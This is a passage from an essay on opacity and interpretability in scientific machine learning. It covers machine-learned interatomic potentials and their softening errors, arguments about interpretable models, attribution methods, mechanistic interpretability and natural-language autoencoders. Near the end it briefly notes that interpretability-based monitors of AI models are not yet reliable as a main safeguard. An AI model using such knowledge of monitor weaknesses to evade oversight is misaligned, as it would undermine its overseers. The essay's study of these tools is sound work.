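Søgaard also considers very large decision trees, which are nested lists of yes-or-no questions. A statistician can usually say how each question came from the data, but nobody can follow a million of them. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to make a model opaque in inference. Opacity in training comes from adjusting the weights in small steps that depend on the order of the data. Other models can also be large or trained this way, so he denies that the opacity of neural networks is unique.

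### Why a complete record of training may not help

A hospital's researchers could keep the code, scans, starting weights and a log of every adjustment, and still not understand why training went as it did. Stein and Raidl (2026) call this learning opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They compare training to complex natural systems and identify three causes: feedback, sensitivity to the starting weights and sensitivity to the training data.

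Even the two-weight network has feedback, because the change in each weight depends on the other. In a large network, each adjustment may depend on all the other weights, so researchers have no manageable formula for the whole process and have to experiment.

Stein and Raidl cite work by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio as evidence that networks are sensitive to their starting weights. Researchers normally draw these weights at random, and in one kind of network, changing only the range they were drawn from altered the test error by up to 12 per cent. As evidence of sensitivity to the data, Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who altered a single training image too slightly for a person to notice. The retrained network changed its answers for 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed the alteration to do this, so an accidental change would probably have much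 less effect. But the experiment shows that looking through the training data is a poor way to predict what a network will learn from them.

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, since a network without these properties could not learn in the same way. Another of their examples suggests that theory can reduce opacity. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network failed to train with one rule for choosing starting weights but succeeded with another, which they had derived by working out mathematically how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers.

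Training also looks less novel when compared with natural systems, since the motion of simulated argon atoms is chaotic too. But chemists can rely on averages, and averages help less with networks. Two tumour networks that start from different weights may be equally accurate on the hospital's scans even if one relies on the mark and the other on the tissue. One could then be much less accurate than the other at another hospital.

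### From two parameters to a billion weights

Chemists and materials scientists now use networks in place of force fields. They call these networks machine-learned interatomic potentials. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, describe the usual design. The total energy is a sum of contributions from the individual atoms,

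E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ,

and the network calculates each contribution from the positions and chemical elements of the atoms nearby. The force on an atom is the slope of the total energy, as in the argon model. But argon needed only ε and σ, whereas *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) is about potentials with a billion parameters or more. "Universal" potentials cover the whole periodic table, so a user can apply one to a new compound without fitting anything.

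The training data come from quantum calculations, mostly with density functional theory (DFT). The training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's energies and forces close to the calculated ones. A typical measure of the misfit is

L = Σ(E − E_DFT)² + c Σ(f − f_DFT)²,

where f stands for the forces and the modeller chooses c, which sets how much the forces count. Once trained, the network is far faster than DFT, so people can simulate many more atoms for longer.

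DFT is an approximation because nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the electrons' energy, so researchers choose among approximate ones. Since the misfit measures only the distance from the DFT results, a perfectly trained network would reproduce their errors too. For argon, the most common approximations leave out the long-range attraction that London worked out in 1930, unless researchers add a correction. A network trained on uncorrected calculations would also lack this attraction, and nobody could discover this by reading its weights.

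Modellers fit ε to laboratory measurements, so its value can compensate for a poor formula. A network trained only on DFT calculations has no measurements to correct it. To change the DFT approximation, researchers have to produce new training data. *MP-ALOE* (2025), for example, presents calculations made with r²SCAN, a newer approximation.

### Forces that are too weak

Deng and colleagues tested three universal neural-network potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on arrangements of atoms unlike most of those in the training data. They measured how well the networks reproduced the results of density functional theory (DFT), so the tests don't show how well the networks describe real materials.

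| Property | Cases tested | Result compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Too low, with few exceptions |
| Energy of missing, extra or misplaced atoms | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in over 90% |
| Energy barrier to a moving magnesium ion | 470 paths | Mostly too low, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts |
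| Forces in strongly disturbed crystals | 1,000 compounds | Too weak in over 90% |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern softening, because the simulated materials behave as if their bonds were too soft. They measure it by plotting the network's forces against the DFT forces and taking the slope of the best-fit line. A slope of 1 means no softening. If the slope is 0.8 and the same ratio holds for small displacements, vibrations are about 11 per cent too slow, since their frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness.

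The effect on moving ions is much larger. The rate at which an ion hops over a barrier B is roughly proportional to e^(−B/kT), and kT is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If the predicted barrier is 0.30 electronvolts too low, the predicted hopping rate is about 100,000 times too high, which could badly mislead someone looking for a good battery material.

Deng and colleagues trace the softening to the training data. Most of the data came from calculations in which the atoms move towards their nearest stable arrangement, where the forces are small. The data included few of the steep slopes further away, and the networks underestimated them. A correction based on a single additional DFT calculation removed much of the error, which suggests that the error was simple and consistent, even though it was spread over an enormous number of weights.

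*Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), by contrast, describes the physical reasons for softening as still unknown and notes that the correction has to be repeated for each chemical system.

Newer training data seem to help. The *MP-ALOE* team took 1,000 crystal structures and moved every atom in a random direction by 5 per cent of the average distance between atoms. Potentials trained on either MP-ALOE or MatPES, another recent collection, no longer appeared to show the softening. Deng and colleagues had instead disturbed their crystals by simulating them at 1,000 kelvin, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

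At least some potentials from 2025 therefore no longer show the fault in a test designed to reveal it. The evidence for 2026 is less clear. *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) studies a related problem, errors that differ between squeezed and stretched materials, and uses data from MPtrj, an older collection of mostly near-stable arrangements. Chemists with a new universal potential would benefit from measuring the slope for the compound they are studying, which takes only a few DFT calculations.

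### A difference of degree or of kind?

The argument that machine learning differs from older models only in degree is that older models also contained fitted numbers without a clear meaning. Few chemists could say what each of the four coefficients for twisting butane means. Hasse and Lenhard's point that no fitted value means much on its own applies equally to the weights 2.2 and 2.7. If Søgaard is right that size makes a model opaque in inference, a force field with a billion parameters would be as opaque in this way as a network with a billion weights.

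In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) argues that size does not explain why networks are opaque. A linear statistical model may have too many parameters for anyone to take in, but each one still measures how much the result changes when a particular variable increases, so a reader can understand any of them individually. The single weights of a network do not correspond to features of the world in this way.

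Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, likewise say that machine-learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, and they connect this with failures in new situations. For instance, one network for clouds and convection broke down when the sea was more than 4 °C warmer. They also discuss AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has learned the results of folding but not the energies that cause it. For example, it can correctly predict the shape of a single chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, although that chain would never take this shape without its partner chains and an iron-containing group called haem.

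However, a missing physical quantity cannot fully explain such failures. The Lennard-Jones formula contains physical quantities, and it still needs different values of ε for argon vapour and liquid argon.

Kieval's own position lies between the two answers. He argues that scientists can give a network indirect meaning by building knowledge of the subject into its design. The designers of AlphaFold 2, for example, built in the rule that the distance between two points cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third. A network with suitable constraints is more likely to have learned something real, even if nobody can interpret its weights. Kieval thinks a general-purpose network deserves less trust on a scientific problem if its design includes no such knowledge.

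Interatomic potentials fit his description well. Their designers ensure that rotating the whole crystal leaves its energy unchanged, and many potentials calculate the forces as the slope of the energy, which prevents the atoms from gaining energy out of nothing. A reader can find these rules in the code. But the quantities deeper in the model have a less clear physical meaning. DFT supplies only the total energy, so if the total for two atoms is 10, their contributions could be 4 and 6 or 3 and 7. Even the value of E₁, which has a physical name, therefore depends partly on accidents of training.

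On balance, parameters like ε seem to differ in kind from the weights of a machine-learned potential. A chemist can ask whether ε is too large, or move the forces among three atoms into a separate term and see how ε changes, but has no comparable question to ask about a single weight. The difference is smaller for the potential as a whole, because its outputs are still energies and forces. Deng and colleagues could summarise its main fault in one number without examining any weights.

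The loss matters most when someone wants to repair the model. A chemist can replace the exponent 12 if it is wrong and refit two numbers. To fix a universal potential that is too soft, the chemist adds training data and retrains it. Retraining may change any of the weights, so someone has to retest everything that worked before.

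## Must a machine-learning model used in science be interpretable?

A chemist who wants a potential that people can understand can either build a model simple enough to read or keep the network and explain its outputs afterwards, often with a second program. People call both approaches "interpretability", but a readable model may be less accurate, while an added explanation may be wrong about the network.

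Researchers increasingly choose models they cannot interpret. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) examines 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of 255 techniques. In the health and social sciences, which have traditionally valued interpretability, neural networks and other methods designed for prediction are displacing methods such as linear regression. Since 2022, researchers have also begun to rely on commercial models whose data and workings they cannot inspect. The study classifies techniques rather than individual models, so a linear regression counts as interpretable even if it has hundreds of variables.

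### One word for several things

Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that interpretability has no agreed meaning. Understanding a model can mean being able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, knowing what each part stands for, or understanding the training algorithm well enough to know that it will always settle on the same solution. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, does well in the last sense. But if it has thousands of inputs, nobody can work through it in a reasonable time, and a small neural network may be easier to follow.

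Even a coefficient with an obvious meaning can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Its value, like that of ε in a model of argon, depends on the rest of the model.

Lipton separates these kinds of transparency from explanations that people add later, such as a written justification or a picture of the pixels that mattered. He points out that people offer only these later explanations for their own decisions. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis but cannot describe what happened in their brain, and the reasons may not be the real ones.

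### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for decisions such as medical treatment or bail. She calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked with a team to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models, because it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

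In 2018, a team trained a neural network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo got the same score with a model that had two parameters.

Rudin also objects to added explanations in principle. If an explanation matched the network in every case, people could discard the network and use the explanation. An explanation must therefore be wrong sometimes, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the user may not know which tenth. An explanation can also predict the network's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a program predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race could imitate the program accurately, and people might conclude that the program itself uses race.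 Rudin thinks journalists made this mistake about COMPAS.

This is a good argument against trusting an explanation just because it imitates a model's outputs. It does not show that every approximate explanation is useless, since scientists routinely rely on approximations. But they need to know where an approximation fails, and explanations added to a model seldom reveal that.

The argument about accuracy is harder to extend to much of science, because protein shapes and arrangements of atoms do not come as a few meaningful columns of data. Lipton notes that linear models often need elaborate, hand-made inputs to perform as well as networks, which makes it unclear what the models' parts mean. Two numbers suffice for argon, but nobody has found a comparably short formula for the whole periodic table. Rudin recommends readable models mainly for high-stakes decisions and for finding faults,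 and accepts that black boxes can be useful as an intermediate step. For images, she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her work gives scientists a good reason to try a simple model first, as the aftershock case suggests, but not to reject a network when the simple model fails.

### Is interpretability the wrong remedy?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people who demand it usually want something else, such as to know that a model is accurate or does not discriminate. They can often find this out more directly by examining the training data and testing the outputs. Lipton similarly argues that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, good enough evidence of accuracy should provide it.

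Lipton lists five aims people have when they ask for interpretability. The table applies each aim to the hospital's tumour network and gives a way to pursue it without looking inside the network.

| Aim | Question about the tumour network | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does it make mistakes that a radiologist would not? | Compare its mistakes with those of radiologists |
| Transferability | Will it work at another hospital? | Test it on that hospital's scans |
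| Fairness | Does it miss more tumours in some groups of patients? | Compare error rates between groups |
| Informativeness | What can a radiologist learn from its answer? | Show similar earlier cases |
| Causality | Does the feature it responds to help to cause the disease? | Run an experiment, once somebody has identified the feature |

Krishnan's argument is most convincing for fairness and transferability, where a check from outside the model can settle the question directly. It is weakest for causality, because researchers have to discover what the network responds to before they can study it.

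Outside tests can also miss a serious fault. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Suppose 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma die, but only 5 per cent of those with asthma do, because doctors treat the asthma patients more aggressively. A model that predicts 5 per cent for the asthma patients is correct, and a test on new patients from the same hospital will confirm it. But if the hospital then uses the model to decide who needs aggressive treatment, patients with asthma will lose the treatment that lowered their death rate.

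Krishnan could reply that a doctor can find this fault without looking inside the model, by comparing its predictions for two patients who differ only in whether they have asthma. This is true, but the doctor must first think of asthma, whereas anyone who reads through the rules of a readable model may notice the fault. Outside tests are a good substitute for interpretability when people know what to look for, but a poorer one otherwise.

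### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Scientists often want a model to help them understand the world as well as predict it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that opacity limits this understanding less than people think. She thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. For example, doctors already have strong evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is malignant, so a network that detects skin cancer in photographs can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its calculations. Another of her examples is a network that seemed to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There is far less evidence linking facial appearance to sexual orientation, so the network explains little, and examining its weights would not provide that evidence.

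Cosmology offers some support. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze, who argues that networks can add to cosmologists' understanding when used alongside simulations of matter clumping under gravity. The simulations already contain the physics, and the understanding gained from the networks depends on the simulations.

In 2022, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan that her claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argued that scientists also need to understand a network to explain a phenomenon with it. A dermatologist may learn from the skin-cancer network that photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis. But without knowing which features the network uses, the dermatologist cannot use it to explain why one mole is dangerous and another is not.

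Evidence that moles and cancer are connected does not show that the network relies on this connection. Scans really do show tumours, yet the tumour network learned to respond to a scanner's mark. Sullivan seems right that a readable model is of little use without independent evidence about its subject, but even with strong evidence about the subject, scientists still need evidence about what the network has learned. They can get some of it from tests such as covering the mark, so they don't always have to interpret the weights.

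### When a network only suggests what to test

Scientists can avoid some of these problems by using a network only as a source of ideas. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. He argues that a network's opacity is harmless in discovery if scientists justify the claim by other means.

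His first example comes from the mathematics of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one pulls or twists the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds were connected but had little idea how. In work published in 2021, mathematicians and researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a network to predict one algebraic invariant, the signature σ, from a list of geometric ones. The network was right for about 78 per cent of the knots in a test set, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so there probably was a connection.

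The team then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric invariant. Three stood out: a length λ and the two parts of a complex number μ, all of which describe the geometry close to the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity,

slope = real part of (λ/μ).

If λ is 16 and μ is 1 + i, for example, then λ/μ is 8 − 8i and the slope is 8. The signature seemed to be roughly half the slope, so the mathematicians conjectured that

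|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and the volume is that of the space around the knot. Several large collections of knots agreed with this. Then the mathematicians constructed knots that violated it. They revised the formula to include another geometric invariant and proved the new version.

The proof does not use the network, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the theorem. The failed conjecture also shows why the independent check was needed. The network had pointed to a real connection, but the first statement of that connection was false, even though plenty of data supported it.

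Duede limits this defence to some uses of networks. When scientists treat an output as a finding, such as a predicted protein shape, he thinks opacity can prevent them from evaluating the reasons for it. Doboszewski and Elder are less worried about such cases and see little need for interpretable methods where scientists have independent checks.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) questions the distinction. Scientists have to judge when a network's suggestions are reliable enough to pursue, so they need some justification before the final test. This matters most when tests are expensive. If a network ranks 10,000 compounds and a laboratory can afford to test 100, the tests will show which of the 100 work, but not whether the network wrongly ranked a better drug 5,000th. The laboratory may never discover that error, and pursuing a mistaken suggestion can waste a year. Duede's argument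 therefore answers the worry about opacity for the claims that scientists finally accept, but not for their choice of what to investigate.

In the knot case, the mathematicians also needed to understand part of how the network worked. Its accuracy of 78 per cent showed that a connection existed, but they had to measure how sensitive the network was to its inputs to learn where to look for that connection.

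### How attribution methods score the inputs

That measurement is an example of an attribution method, which scores each input for its influence on an output. Many such methods use the slope

sᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the output y changes as the input xᵢ changes. If y = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the scores are 3 and 0.1, so the first input matters more. A computer can find the slopes for every pixel in an image at once, using much the same calculation as in training. Researchers often display the results as a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential pixels are brightest.

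A slope describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a network's tumour score rises with the brightness of a spot until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays level. At a brightness of 2, the slope is zero, so the method assigns no importance to the brightness that produced the high score. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce quite a different map.

Other methods cover part of the input and record how the output changes, but they can miss features that matter. If a scan contains two signs of a tumour and either is enough for a high score, covering just one does not change the score, so both appear irrelevant. A third approach makes many small variations of one input and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model is easy to read, but it describes the network's behaviour only for inputs close to the original.

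Rudin shows how little a saliency map may explain. In her example, a photograph's map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Someone who saw only the map for the correct label might think the network had recognised the dog for a good reason.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google tested whether attribution methods find the pixels that matter. They used each method to rank the pixels in a large collection of photographs, removed the highest-ranked pixels, and trained a new network on what was left. If a method ranks pixels well, removing its top choices should lower accuracy much more than removing pixels at random. Removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random lowered accuracy from about 77 to 64 per cent. Several popular methods did no better than random removal. Some newer methods, which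 combine the scores from many slightly altered copies of an image, did better.

Attribution probably worked for the knots because the inputs were few and each had a known mathematical meaning. The mathematicians also treated the scores as a hint. A doctor who must quickly decide on treatment using an attribution map of thousands of pixels is in a much worse position. Even a perfect map would explain only a network's outputs, and the opacity of learning that Stein and Raidl describe would remain.

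### Can researchers recover the program inside a network?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find the computation that leads from a model's inputs to its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a binary back into readable source code. Researchers record a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, and work out how one part of the network affects another. They can then change an activation and see whether the output changes as they expected.

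Elhage and colleagues studied small language models with at most two layers. They found components they called induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head helps the model continue "Marie" with "Curie". This explains the model's output by describing a procedure, which no saliency map does. But GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and other components that the small models lacked.

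Complete explanations have proved difficult even for tiny networks. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes models that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, trained on simple tasks. One of them reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest. It has 16 internal units, so it needs

16 + (16 × 16) + (10 × 16) = 432

weights: 16 for the input, 256 between the units, and 160 for the output. The researchers put substantial effort into this model without fully understanding it. The largest model they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

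Their standard is strict, because they want to calculate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. Before any analysis, a person could estimate that a model choosing among ten positions will be right 10 per cent of the time, and a better explanation should give an estimate closer to the true figure. Most scientists would accept a weaker standard, but a potential with a billion weights is more than two million times as large as the model they failed to explain.

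Other researchers think the prospects for interpreting neural networks are much better. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit, after finding examples such as a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames ordinary design problems and weak tools for most of this confusion. Almost no units in the last layer of one early image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the design, with the same size and training data. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe individual units concisely and predict when they will be active.

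Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and both works come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In a test from outside the company, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single units to detect harmful text (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The units generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the descriptions are informative. But a person could describe every unit and still not know how the units together produce an answer, much as Beisbart's Susan could check every step of a simulation without understanding its outcome.

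Two leading laboratories no longer have complete explanation of their models as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce, but translating its internal activity into text was proving feasible.

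### Turning activations into text

Earlier tools for studying activations produce results that experts must then interpret, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. The newer method produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. One language model receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. A second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. The team measures success by

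1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation was still missing.

This score does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The team keeps the descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries of ordinary passages, but false statements still occur. Given a text about a dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words is more likely to be true.

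To test whether the descriptions capture anything that affects the output, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot. The descriptions of the activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had a rhyme prepared. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The poem then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had identified something relevant, but the edit failed about half the time, so the description leaves a lot out.

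Researchers have also learned something new from the method. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language on the basis of weak clues. This led the team to inspect the training data, where they found questions translated into English and paired with untranslated answers. The data independently confirmed the explanation, as the proof did for the knots.

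According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind on its working models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Chemists cannot apply these tools directly to an interatomic potential, because both models in the method start as copies of the network under study, which must therefore already produce language. A potential produces only energies and forces, so chemists would first have to find another way to connect its activations to words, and then check the resulting descriptions against known chemistry.
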